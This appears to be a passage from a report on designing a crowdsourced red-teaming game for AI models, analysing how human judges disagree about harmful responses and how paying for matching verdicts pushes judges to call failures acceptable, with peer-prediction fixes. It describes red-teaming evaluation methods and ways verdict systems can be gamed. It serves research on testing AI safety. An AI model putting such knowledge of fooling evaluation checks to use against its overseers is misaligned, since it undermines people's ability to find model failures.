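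A shared culture can have the same effect, but in that case it is often harder to say that anyone has made a mistake. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, showed 1,000 prompt-image pairs from *Adversarial Nibbler* to 637 people, recruited evenly from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. They simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people from one group and five from everyone else. For 17 of the 450 pairs that might show bias, White panels would probably pass the pair and other panels would probably flag it. Two White judges could match on "no failure" for any of those 17 without either being careless.

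### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons why people disagree about safety. Some people misunderstand the task, which the organiser should address with better instructions, and some read an unclear rule differently, which calls for a clearer rule. Others have different values, and then the organiser should decide whose judgement counts.

To find out which was which, they wrote software that learned a short set of rules from each DICES rater's verdicts and compared it with rules learned from the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the user instead of the chatbot. Others called a response unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts had accepted such responses, but the instructions were unclear on this point. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth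 was flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before bringing up Mount Everest. Raters in their late twenties to early forties tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Unclear rules are the easiest of these problems to fix. When one model in Wan and colleagues' study was asked for fake news, it wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the automated evaluators flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody. A judge could reasonably call it a failure because the model did what it was asked, or acceptable because nobody would believe it. Wan and colleagues settled such cases in their own written guideline. Instructions for weapons or hacking counted as a failure even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could cause harm. The rules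 of a red-teaming game need to be as specific.

Differences between groups remain even when everyone answers the same question, but they are usually modest. Rastogi and colleagues found that if a random woman and a random man rated how harmful they personally found the same image, the woman would give the higher rating 55% of the time. In the same comparison between a Black rater and a White rater, the Black rater would give the higher rating 57% of the time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a similar result for text, in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did.

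Knowing which groups a person belongs to also does little to predict their answers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings, or about 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts and asked people to rate prompts, not responses.

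*STAR* tested whether annotators judge differently when they belong to the group under attack. Members of that group normally judged these conversations, but the organisers also gave some to outsiders for comparison. Members reported more broken hate speech rules than outsiders did, but for stereotypes the gap was only 44% to 41%, which could be chance. The two groups also objected to different things, so members weren't simply stricter. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's bigoted statement, and they were more willing to excuse a response that contained a refusal or a disclaimer.

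How much judges disagree also depends on what they are judging. Rastogi and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they had favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, agreement was about 0.80 for text prompts, and ranged from 0.53 for one model's responses to 0.82 for another's. An organiser therefore can't assume that judges' error rates measured on one model will hold for another.

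### When only a minority sees the harm

Suppose a response insults a group indirectly, and 10% of the players belong to that group. If 80% of them flag the response and 10% of everyone else does, 17% of all players will flag it. Two random judges will then match on "failure" 3% of the time and on "no failure" 69% of the time, so they are more than 20 times as likely to agree that the response is harmless as to agree that it is harmful. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because several pairs would have to match on "failure".

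An organiser who uses the agreement rate to measure quality might never notice this. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data for AI, argues that high agreement scores often come from removing dissenting labels or the people who give them. A game could remove dissenters indirectly, because a player who flags the response above would match a random partner only 17% of the time and might leave after enough low scores.

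One remedy is to pair people within the affected group, where two members would match on "failure" 64% of the time. This works only if members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and Rastogi and colleagues found that they often don't. They divided agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was nearly 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.04 for women. For East Asian men it was 0.91, so they agreed with one another slightly less than with outsiders. Pairing all players by gender or ethnicity would therefore achieve little. It makes more sense to select players by group only for attacks on a particular group, which *STAR* sent to members of that group. Medical questions could likewise go to medical professionals.

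Even this has practical drawbacks. Players would have to disclose their ethnicity or other personal details, which the organiser usually couldn't check. Members of minorities would have to read more abuse aimed at them. Random pairing is less effective against collusion in small groups, and there may not be enough players to form pairs at all. *STAR* paid its participants and still could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted.

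The organiser could instead record split verdicts, because the responses that judges disagree on can include a large share of the real failures. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses, all eight accepted 918 and all eight flagged 10. The evaluators split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had labelled as successful attacks, so a rule that required all eight to agree would have missed most of the attacks.

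A single split between two people is much weaker evidence. In the first version of the running example, two judges split on 1,870 of the 10,000 responses, and only 160 of those (9%) are failures. Even ten verdicts may not be enough to recognise a minority view. If a fifth of all people see a real harm in a response, about two judges in ten will flag it, but 26% of acceptable responses will also get at least two flags through ordinary mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a hate speech dataset with three annotators per post, where a 2–1 split could mean that the dissenter applied a different standard or that someone misread the post.

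Split verdicts become more useful when the organiser also knows who gave them. If the same players repeatedly flag one kind of response that others pass, they probably have a different standard, and software like that of Oesterling and colleagues could describe that standard. But their raters had all judged the same 350 conversations. Players in a public game would judge different responses, so the organiser would need to show some responses to many people. Short written reasons would also help, and players who have just failed to match could provide them.

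*STAR* used such reasons for arbitration. Both annotators explained their ratings, and an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations before giving another rating. Arbitrators generally weighed the arguments instead of just picking a side, and they often identified the word behind the disagreement, such as whether a fictional story can "promote" hate. The organiser can use this to decide which rule to rewrite. Only ratings at least two points apart went to arbitration. This limited the number of cases, but it left out pairs of "probably broken" and "probably not broken", which are opposite answers.

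Arbitration works well only if the arbitrator is better than the judges. Suppose an arbitrator in the running example reviews all 1,870 splits but makes independent mistakes at the same rate as the judges. The game would then accept 90% of the failures instead of 64%, but only 63% of accepted responses would be real failures, down from 77%. With an expert who flags 95% of failures and 2% of acceptable responses, the game would accept 94% of the failures, and about 79% of accepted responses would be real failures. The expert would have to review nearly one in five responses.

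Experts can disagree as well. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had experts rate AI responses about mental health and found the experts least consistent in judging whether a response kept appropriate boundaries. In such cases, the arbitrator's decision sets a standard that later judges can follow, and the organiser should publish it in the rules. Arbitration also begins only when two judges disagree, so the 475 acceptable responses that fool everyone would never reach an arbitrator.

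## Why paying for matches favours obvious answers

Judges earn points by matching a partner's answer, so those who want points do best to predict that answer and have no direct reason to report what they see. They could do this without agreeing on a code or any other plan, and without thinking of it as cheating. Lehmann (2024) calls output-agreement games "disguised guessing games" in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check.

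When players in the ESP Game guessed what their partner would type, their labels became vaguer but were seldom false. In a red-teaming game, guessing the partner's answer would often produce false verdicts. Most responses are acceptable, so the safest guess is that the partner sees no failure, and a player who does see one has a reason not to report it.

### Common words come first

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) models mathematically how two players label one image. A fixed list contains all the words that describe the image, ranked by how common they are in English. Each player first chooses between low effort, which means thinking of a few words from the most common part of the list, and high effort, which means thinking of a few words from anywhere on it. The player then decides what order to type them in. If one player types "dog", "grass", "terrier"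 and the other types "grass", "terrier", "dog", they match on "grass" once each has typed two words.

The ESP Game had a time limit and gave the same points for every word, so players had good reason to match as early as possible and no reason to care which word they matched on. Jain and Parkes call these match-early preferences. They prove that if both players type their words from most to least common, neither can do better by changing the order alone, which makes this order an equilibrium. When players also choose how much effort to make, making little effort and typing common words first is an equilibrium too, unless all the words are equally common.

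Low effort is the best choice even against a partner who puts in high effort and then types common words first. That partner thinks of common words more often than rare ones, so a player who sticks to common words tends to match sooner. The proof does not depend on effort being unpleasant. Even if rare words came to mind without effort, players would do better without them, because a rare word uses up a turn and seldom produces a match.

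Real players behaved much as the model predicts. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) examined labels from Google's version of the game. Colours made up more than 10% of the taboo words, and 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". The paper points out that a player who recognises an oak has a much better chance of matching on "tree", "leaves" or "green" than on "oak". It also measured how hard each word was to predict from the taboo words. Players' first suggestions averaged 8.7 bits of information, and their fifth and later suggestions averaged 11.7. Each extra bit halves a word's probability, so the later suggestions were about eight times less likely. Players may not have chosen this order deliberately, since obvious words also come to mind first.

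Robertson and colleagues then wrote a program that played the game without seeing the image, using only the taboo words and statistics about which labels had occurred together in the past. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", for instance, it typed "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". Over 205 games, it matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 images that had taboo words. The program relied on the taboo words to choose its guesses, and these figures imply that it matched on only about a tenth of the images that had none.

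The program had several tries at each image, typing about four words on average, and it could match only on words that a person who saw the image had also typed, so its matches were usually correct. Robertson and colleagues objected that the game's labels were too obvious to be worth a person's time, not that they were wrong. In a red-teaming game, judges could agree on an obvious answer that is false, such as "no failure" for a failure, whereas an obvious image label such as "tree" for an oak is vague but still correct.

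### What both players know

A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the partner might not know the species. Waggoner and Chen (2014) use this example in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* and conclude that output agreement can get players to reveal only common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in this strict sense if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. If one player can't tell a dachshund from other dogs, "dog" can be common knowledge but "dachshund" can't.

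Waggoner and Chen prove that, for any question and any pair of players, output agreement has an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge, and either would lose by giving a different one.

There is also a proof that no other scoring rule can guarantee more specific answers unless the organiser can check the answers or assume something about what the players know. Suppose a pharmacist and a layperson judge two responses about drug doses, one correct and the other dangerous. The layperson can't tell them apart and gives the same verdict on both. Any given verdict from the pharmacist therefore earns the same on either response, so the pharmacist gains nothing by distinguishing them.

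Paying for matches would also favour obvious answers when judges have to choose a rule. If the list of rules included a broad one against "harmful content", a judge who noticed a subtle case of defamation might choose the broad rule because their partner is more likely to choose it. The organiser can avoid this by leaving catch-all rules off the list.

Output agreement also has easily found uninformative equilibria, in which players' answers do not depend on the item. If one judge always answers "no failure", the other's best reply is to do the same, and neither has to read anything. Waggoner and Chen show that practically every scoring rule has such an equilibrium if the organiser can't check answers. Rarity points and peer prediction can make such play less rewarding, but they can't rule it out.

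Two judges who start by answering honestly can also reason their way to an uninformative equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example whose numbers can describe an expert and a layperson judging 100 responses. Of these, 40 are acceptable, 35 are subtle failures and 25 are blatant failures. The expert recognises all 60 failures but can't tell which ones the layperson will notice. The layperson notices only the blatant failures and considers each of the other 75 responses more likely acceptable than not.

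1. When the expert sees a failure, there is a 58% chance (35 in 60) that the layperson will answer "no failure". The expert therefore scores more often by answering "no failure" too.
2. The layperson realises that the expert now answers "no failure" every time, and starts to do the same.

Both judges end up calling all 100 responses acceptable, although 60 are failures. They do this even for the 25 blatant failures, where both are certain that the model broke a rule.

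This result depends on the expert being unable to tell blatant failures from subtle ones. If the expert could tell them apart, and the layperson knew this, both could safely flag the 25 blatant failures, but the expert would still not flag the 35 subtle ones. The result also depends on players thinking about what their partners think, which many people playing for fun will not bother to do.

Asking for a number avoids part of the problem. Waggoner and Chen prove that if players estimate an average and lose points according to the square of the gap between their answers, the same kind of reasoning leads them to the answer that follows from their common knowledge. Judges could, for example, estimate the probability that a response is a failure. But the only common knowledge the expert and the layperson have is that 60% of all the responses are failures. They would therefore answer "60%" every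 time, which is accurate on average but doesn't help identify which responses are failures.

### Why silence pays when failures are rare

In the running example, 5% of responses are failures, and an honest judge flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the acceptable responses. This table shows how often a judge would match.

| | Partner answers honestly | Partner always answers "no failure" |
|---|---|---|
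| Judge answers honestly | 81% | 86.5% |
| Judge always answers "no failure" | 86.5% | 100% |

A judge who always answers "no failure" outscores an honest one with either kind of partner. A program could do this by giving the same answer every time, whereas the program that played the ESP Game without seeing the image needed statistics about words.

Honest judges lose points when they flag something. Out of 10,000 responses, a judge flags 1,350, and an honest partner flags 415 of those. A judge who thinks a response is a failure therefore has a 31% chance of matching the partner by saying so, and a 69% chance by answering "no failure". When a judge sees nothing wrong, the honest answer produces a match 89% of the time.

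This calculation follows a general principle from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) that, under rules of this kind, the expected reward for an answer is the probability that the partner gives the same answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) shows that honesty is the best reply to an honest partner if, whatever one player has seen, the partner is more likely to have seen the same thing than any particular alternative. The running example meets this condition for "no failure" but not for "failure".

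With two possible verdicts, the partner must be more likely than not to agree with a flag. In terms of the base rate (*b*) and the shares of failures (*s*) and acceptable responses (*f*) that a judge flags, the partner agrees with a flag with probability

(*b* × *s*² + (1 − *b*) × *f*²) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

As long as *s* is above one half, this exceeds one half when

*b* / (1 − *b*) > *f* × (½ − *f*) / (*s* × (*s* − ½)).

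For the judges in the example, the right-hand side is 1/6, so flagging pays only if the base rate is above 1/7, or about 14%.

| Base rate | Chance that an honest partner agrees with a flag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 14% | about 50% |
| 42% | 70% |

The last row uses the share of submissions that graders accepted at DEF CON in 2023. An organiser can therefore make honesty more attractive by showing judges only responses that an author claims are failures. But if the developer fixes the model and authors' claims become less reliable, judges will again have an incentive to always answer "no failure". Even at a base rate of 42%, two judges who do this will match every time, while two honest judges will match only 76% of the time.

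Requiring judges to match on the rule as well increases their incentive not to flag a response. If two judges who both flag a response choose the same rule four times out of five, the chance of matching on a flag falls from 31% to 25%.

Shared mistakes reduce the incentive to avoid flagging, but they do so by rewarding false alarms. Suppose again that every judge mistakes the same 475 acceptable responses for failures. A partner will then agree with a flag 61% of the time, so flagging is worthwhile even at a base rate of 5%, although most matches on "failure" will be false alarms. A judge who wants points has reason to flag whatever looks bad to other people, and an alarming but harmless response can be safer to flag than a subtle failure.

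The share of failures that pairs confirm would fall quickly as judges learned to answer "no failure" regardless of what they saw. If 30% of judges always did this, pairs would confirm 31% of failures instead of 64%, because both partners have to answer honestly to confirm one. Meanwhile, the overall rate of agreement would rise from 81% to 85%.

With an honest partner, staying silent earns a judge about five extra matches per 100 responses. The gain is much larger if judges can work at their own pace, because a judge who always gives the same answer doesn't need to read. Someone who clicks every 3 seconds will get through ten times as many responses as someone who reads for 30 seconds. A minimum time per response would remove most of that advantage, but judges could still answer without reading.

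### How borderline failures disappear

The 31% is an average over all flags. A judge who sees a shop's chatbot give out a customer's address can be almost certain that their partner will flag it, so the judge will probably flag it too. Judges are most tempted to stay silent when a response only just seems to break a rule.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyses what happens when people's impressions vary by degree but they must choose between two answers. In its main example, two graders each call an essay "high" or "low" and score if they agree. Each grader's impression combines the quality of the essay with a personal error, and the two vary equally. A grader's best guess about the partner's impression is therefore only half as far from the average as the grader's own. Suppose the organiser sets the line between "low" and "high" at 0.1,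 where 0 is average. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should answer "high", but the partner's impression has only a 48% chance of being above the line, so "low" is more likely to match.

When graders just above the line switch to "low", the line in effect moves up to perhaps 0.13. Graders just above the new line then have the same reason to switch, and the line keeps moving until everyone answers "low" for every essay. If the line starts below 0, it moves the other way until everyone answers "high". It stays in place only if it starts at exactly 0, and even then the slightest error will set it moving.

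Failures are rare, so a red-teaming game would start with its line far above the average. Suppose judges' impressions followed the same pattern and the organiser wanted them to flag the worst 13.5% of responses, as in the running example. A judge trying to match a partner who did this should flag only the worst 1.4%. If the partner flagged only 1.4%, the judge's best reply would be to flag about five responses in a million. Real judges would not calculate this and would adjust gradually, but Frongillo and colleagues find that the line moves in the same direction even if only a small share of players adjust at a time.

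The result is less bleak when judges' impressions fall into separate clusters, because a stable boundary can then exist between them. A rule against giving out customers' addresses might work for this reason, since a response usually either contains an address or doesn't. Impressions of stereotypes are more likely to vary gradually, so flags for stereotypes would probably be among the first to disappear.

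### Do people expect others to see what they see?

The analysis so far applies to judges who estimate their partners' answers correctly. People often don't, and their mistakes could keep them honest. In *Inducing honest reporting of private information in the presence of social projection*, Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2017) prove that when people believe their own answer to a multiple-choice question is the most popular one, a rule that pays for agreement gives an honest answer the highest expected reward. They call this belief social projection, a strong form of what psychologists call the false-consensus effect. A judge who sees a failure and assumes that most people would see it too will flag it.

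Other experiments suggest that people project their own knowledge and feelings onto others. In *The Biases of Others*, Danz, Madarasz and Wang found that people tend to think others have the same information as they do, and expect others to make the same mistake about them. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) had people predict how much more of a tedious task others would be willing to do. The predictors projected their own current feelings about the task onto the workers, even when the two plainly differed.

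In the running example, partial projection could be enough to make a judge expect a match on "failure". Suppose the judge's estimate is a weighted average of 100%, the figure under full projection, and 31%, the correct figure. The judge will expect a match on "failure" more often than not if projection has a weight of more than 28%. At a base rate of 1%, the weight would need to be more than 41%.

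But playing the game corrects this belief. After 150 responses, an honest judge will have flagged about 20 and matched on about 6 of them. A player who cares about points will probably notice that flags seldom earn points. The organiser could hide the result of each match, but that would make the game less fun and stop judges from learning from their mistakes.

Direct tests of paying for agreement have produced mixed results. Carvalho and colleagues tried it on Mechanical Turk and found "some evidence" that answers were more accurate than without a direct reward for honesty. Accuracy was higher still when the researchers briefly mentioned the payment rule's theoretical properties.

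In *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games*, Huang and Fu (2012) split 150 Mechanical Turk workers into five equal groups and asked them to rate 20 pairs of sentences for similarity of meaning, from 0 to 5. One group used a plain labelling page. Another played a full output-agreement game with points, a leaderboard and a simulated live partner, whose answers came from earlier workers. In the game, 68% of the ratings were within one point of the reference rating, compared with 59% on the plain page. The points and leaderboard seem to have made the difference, because the game did just as well without the simulated partner (69%), whereas telling workers how their answers compared with someone else's, without awarding points, did not help significantly.

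Workers who received poor answers from their partners gave ratings of about the same quality as those who received good ones, so they do not seem to have been copying their partners' standards. Huang and Fu conclude that people tried harder simply because they knew someone would evaluate their answers. Points could have the same effect on judges who would otherwise skim.

However, the experiment could hardly have detected a drift towards obvious answers. The reference ratings were averages of five workers' ratings, and Huang and Fu dropped the 5 sentence pairs on which the most common answer among their 150 workers differed from the reference. On the remaining 15, a popular answer was by definition a good one. Workers also had only 20 rounds to learn what other people tended to say. Huang and Fu explain their results with a mathematical model in which lazy workers choose a rating at random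 and match one time in six, but two lazy workers who always chose 3 would match every time. Huang and Fu doubt that their findings extend to tasks without a clear right answer.

*Enhancing reliability using peer consistency evaluation in human computation* (Huang and Fu, 2013) found that scoring workers against each other could produce better results than scoring them against known answers. Merely telling workers that their answers would become the standard for judging later workers also improved their performance significantly. An organiser could tell judges the same thing at no cost, provided it was true.

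The most discouraging evidence comes from a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann describes. Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly received one of two signals and reported which one. A form of peer prediction set their pay based on one another's reports, and the researchers showed them what each combination of reports would earn. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid more. A control group that received a flat fee was more truthful. Lehmann cautions that the set-up made the payment rule unusually easy to exploit, and that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

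Judging a response in red-teaming takes effort, as rating sentences did for Huang and Fu's workers, so judges may read more carefully if they earn points. But regular players would also have many rounds to learn which answers score, as Gao and colleagues' workers did. Newcomers are therefore more likely to flag what they see than the players at the top of the leaderboard, who would supply far more of the verdicts.

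## Scoring matches so that informative answers pay

Plain matching rewards judges for giving the most likely answer, which is "no failure" when failures are rare. The organiser can change this by adjusting the reward for a match or choosing which responses judges see. For a public game, the best fix is probably to put more failures in the queue and give a larger reward for matching on "failure". More elaborate rules have stronger theoretical guarantees, but players would struggle to follow them, and they still reward judges for agreeing on the wrong thing.

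### Taboo answers

The ESP Game's taboo words have no useful equivalent for a yes-or-no verdict. If "failure" became taboo after the first match, later pairs could only answer "no failure", so they would match every time without reading anything.

Taboo answers make more sense when players name what is wrong. A shop's chatbot might insult a customer and give out someone else's address in the same response. If the insult is taboo, later pairs have a reason to notice the leaked address. They also need the option of answering "nothing else", or they will have to invent a second failure when there is only one. But "nothing else" then becomes the safe answer, just as "no failure" was.

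Taboo words did not make the ESP Game's labels less predictable. Robertson and colleagues measured how much information each label in Google's version added to the labels an image already had. The first label carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth only 7.5, which makes the fifth about three times as easy to predict. The researchers suggested hiding the taboo words and telling players only how many there were. A match on a hidden taboo word would earn nothing, so players would probably start with less obvious words. Hiding taboo answers would also help in red-teaming, because judges who see one can infer that earlier pairs have already found a failure.

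### Points for rare answers

Google awarded between 50 and 150 points for a match, depending on how specific the word was. Robertson and colleagues thought this range was too narrow. Their program, which played without seeing the images, chose the same first word 95% of the time whether it was trying to maximize matches or points. The points also didn't depend on which labels an image already had. "Red" adds little information to an image already labelled "sunset" and "sky", but more to one labelled "face" and "nose".

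One proposal was to award −log₂(*p*) points for a match, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to the matched word as the next label. A word with a probability of 1 in 4 would earn 2 points, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would earn 10. Players could be told they were trying to outwit a machine, which would display "I saw that coming!" after an obvious match.

These points may still be too low to make rare words worth trying. If the partner types only one word, with a 1/4 chance of typing the common word and a 1/1,024 chance of typing the rare one, the common word earns 0.5 points on average (2 × 1/4) and the rare one about 0.01 (10 × 1/1,024). Trying the rare word first makes sense only if the player can still enter the common one afterward.

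Jain and Parkes analyse a version of the game in which players care only about how rare the matched word is, not how soon they match. If both players make the same effort, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium. High effort can also be an equilibrium, for example if the second most common word is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, and points rise by a fixed amount with each step towards rarer words. Points that at least double with each step also work. Google's game did not meet these conditions because it kept a time limit. Even when they are met, low effort remains an equilibrium, although players then match on the rarer of the easy words.

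The organiser could apply the same idea to verdicts by paying 1 divided by the share of answers that give that verdict. In the running example, where 5% of responses are failures, honest judges flag 13.5% of responses. A match on "failure" would therefore earn 7.4 points and a match on "no failure" about 1.2. With an honest partner, a judge could expect these points:

| | Answers "failure" | Answers "no failure" |
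|---|---|---|
| Judge thinks it is a failure | 2.28 | 0.80 |
| Judge thinks it is acceptable | 0.80 | 1.03 |

Honesty is now the best reply in both cases. The partner no longer has to be more likely than not to agree with a flag; flagging 31% of the responses that the judge considers failures and only 11% of the others is enough. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* describes the peer truth serum, a well-known rule of this type, as a generalisation of output agreement that needs a weaker assumption.

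The weakness is that two judges who always answer "failure" earn 7.4 points per response, while two honest judges average 1.2. Updating the shares would solve this if every judge always answered "failure", because that answer would then make up 100% of answers and a match would earn only 1 point. But a few such judges in a large crowd would barely change the shares.

Paying more for matches on rare rules would be even riskier. Jain and Parkes assume that players type only words that fit the image, but a judge can choose a rule that the response doesn't break. If self-harm were the rarest category and paid the most, judges would have a reason to choose it for responses that don't involve self-harm. Matches should therefore pay the same for every rule.

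A third player can also push a pair away from obvious answers. *KissKissBan* (Ho, Chang and colleagues, 2009) describes an image-labelling game in which two partners try to agree on a description while a "blocker" tries to stop them by typing words they then can't use to match. The most effective words to block are the obvious ones. In a red-teaming game, though, a good blocker would ban the correct answer whenever a response broke only one rule, so blocking would suit a separate round better, in which players list everything wrong with a response that other judges have already confirmed as a failure.

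### Putting more failures in the queue

The organiser can also keep the scoring unchanged and make failures more common. If half the responses are failures, an honest partner agrees with 72% of an honest judge's flags and 77% of their "no failure" verdicts, so under plain matching, a judge with an honest partner scores best by answering honestly. Two honest judges match 75% of the time, while a judge who always answers "no failure" matches an honest partner only 55% of the time. However, two judges who both always answer "no failure" still score higher than two honest judges, because they match every time.

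The organiser can enrich the queue by planting failures it has already confirmed. Reaching 50% in the running example would take 9,000 planted failures, and judges would spend nearly half their time on responses the organiser already understood. About 1,100 would lift the base rate just above one in seven, the point at which flagging becomes worthwhile. However, the planted failures must be about as hard to spot as the new ones. Blatant failures raise the average chance that a partner will agree with a flag, but a judge looking at a subtle failure can tell that it isn't one of them.

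Planting changes judges' incentives, but it doesn't make a match stronger evidence about a new response. Only 5% of new responses are failures, so when judges match on "failure" for a new response, they are still correct only 77% of the time.

Filtering changes both. Suppose a model judge screens the queue and lets through 90% of the failures and 5% of the acceptable responses. Players then see 450 failures and 475 acceptable responses, but never see the other 50 failures. If the players' mistakes are independent of the filter's, a match on "failure" is correct 98% of the time. But the same alarming wording may fool both the filter and the players. If every player mistakes all 475 acceptable responses for failures, the figure drops to 38%.

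Blockchains rely on participants to check one another's work and have a similar problem, which Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) call the verifier's dilemma in *It Takes Two*. If checking deters all cheating, there is nothing to find, and a verifier does best by reporting success without looking. They propose planting signals for verifiers to find and scoring two verifiers against each other. Their worked example plants signals in half of all stages. A verifier who skips the check can't expect to profit, provided the other one is honest. The proof also assumes that nobody mistakes honest work for cheating, but the judges in the running example flag 10% of acceptable responses.

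### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

Peer prediction is a family of rules that score people's answers by how well they fit other people's, without knowing the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a peer prediction rule under which blind agreement earns nothing. It requires each judge to answer about several responses. In its simplest form, it works like this:

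1. Two judges both give a verdict on response A. One of them also judges response B, and the other judges response C.
2. Both gain a point if their verdicts on A match.
3. Both lose a point if the verdict on B matches the verdict on C.

The verdicts on B and C concern different responses, so they can match only by chance or because the judges favour the same answer. Two judges who always answer "no failure" gain a point for matching on the same response and lose it for matching on B and C, so they score zero. Honest judges agree more often about the same response than about different ones, so they score above zero on average.

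| | Match on the same response | Match on different responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest, 5% failures | 81.3% | 76.6% | 0.047 |
| Both honest, 50% failures | 75% | 50.5% | 0.245 |
| Both always answer "no failure" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one always answers "no failure", 5% failures | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0 |

Suppose a share *b* of responses are failures, and judges flag a share *s* of the failures and a share *f* of the acceptable responses. Two honest judges then score an average of 2 × *b* × (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *f*)² points.

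The rule also removes the reason to leave a failure unflagged. When a judge flags a response, an honest partner has a 31% chance of having flagged it too, but only a 13.5% chance of having flagged some other response. Flagging therefore raises the judge's score on average, even though the partner will probably disagree.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone makes an effort and answers honestly. They assume that judges do better than guessing, don't know who their partners are, and have the same expectations about every response before reading it. They also assume judges don't know which of their verdicts count for the bonus and which for the penalty. If there is any chance that a trusted, reasonably accurate judge will also assess each response, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The organiser's staff could anonymously serve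 as these trusted judges, but if they did so rarely, other judges would have little reason to adapt to them.

In practice, the scores are also small and noisy. An honest judge would need about 600 scored responses at a base rate of 5%, or about 30 at 50%, before their average score was two standard errors above zero. Comparing judges' overall rates of flagging, instead of a single pair of verdicts, would roughly halve these numbers. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes tested such rules in simulations with three million student peer assessments from online courses. They treat variable scores as a matter of fairness and of whether participants can learn from them.

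The rule needs adjusting when there are more than two answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) shows that it works as intended if a judge who sees one answer has reason to think the partner is less likely than usual to give any other. Overlapping labels violate this condition. A judge who sees harassment has reason to think the partner is more likely than usual to answer "hate speech", so both judges would score more by using a single label for harassment and hate speech. Shnayder and colleagues checked the condition on 104 grading questions from online courses, using 325,523 assessments. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

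Correlated agreement counts two different answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. No strategy then earns more than honesty, and answering without looking always earns less. However, judges may gain nothing by distinguishing harassment from hate speech, and the organiser has to learn which answers go together. The number of responses needed for the theoretical guarantee grows with the cube of the number of answer options, so nine options (eight rules plus "no failure") would need about 90 times as many responses as a two-option verdict.

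### Agreement on the wrong thing

Under either version, two judges who both swap their answers, calling every apparent failure acceptable and every acceptable response a failure, score the same as two honest judges. Shnayder and colleagues consider this unlikely because it takes coordination and doesn't raise the judges' scores, but it could still appeal to someone who wants to spoil the results. A judge who swaps answers while their partner is honest loses points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a related rule would give that judge full points.

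Agreeing on a surface feature is a more serious problem because it can score far higher than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues mention students who might grade essays by their length, and image labellers who might go by the colour of the top-left pixel. Suppose half the responses are longer than average and two judges flag exactly those, which takes almost no reading. Their answers always match on the same response and match half the time on different ones, so they average 0.5 points. That is about ten times what honest judges score at a base rate of 5%, and twice what they score at 50%.

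Shnayder and colleagues show that judges do best by reporting honestly if agreeing on the intended judgement earns more than agreeing on any other feature of a response could. That condition is hard to meet when failures are rare, because judges can agree perfectly about a response's length but make mistakes about failures, and have few failures to agree about. The other feature may also seem relevant to the task, so judges who flag any response that mentions a weapon may believe they are being careful.

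Shared mistakes raise scores for the same reason. When every judge in the running example mistakes the same 475 acceptable responses for failures, honest judges average 0.128 points instead of 0.047, even though most of their matches on "failure" are false alarms.

Subtracting chance agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does, can also lead judges to flag too much. In Frongillo and colleagues' model, judges paid for plain matching stop flagging. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a judge whose partner flags the worst 13.5% of responses would do best to flag the worst 38%, and both would keep flagging more until each flagged half. The rule pays most when answers are evenly split, whatever standard the organiser has set.

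### Asking for predictions or explanations

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 20% of judges flag a response as a failure, but judges typically predicted 10%. The judges who flagged it gain, even though most judges disagreed with them. This could help when only a minority notices a harm.

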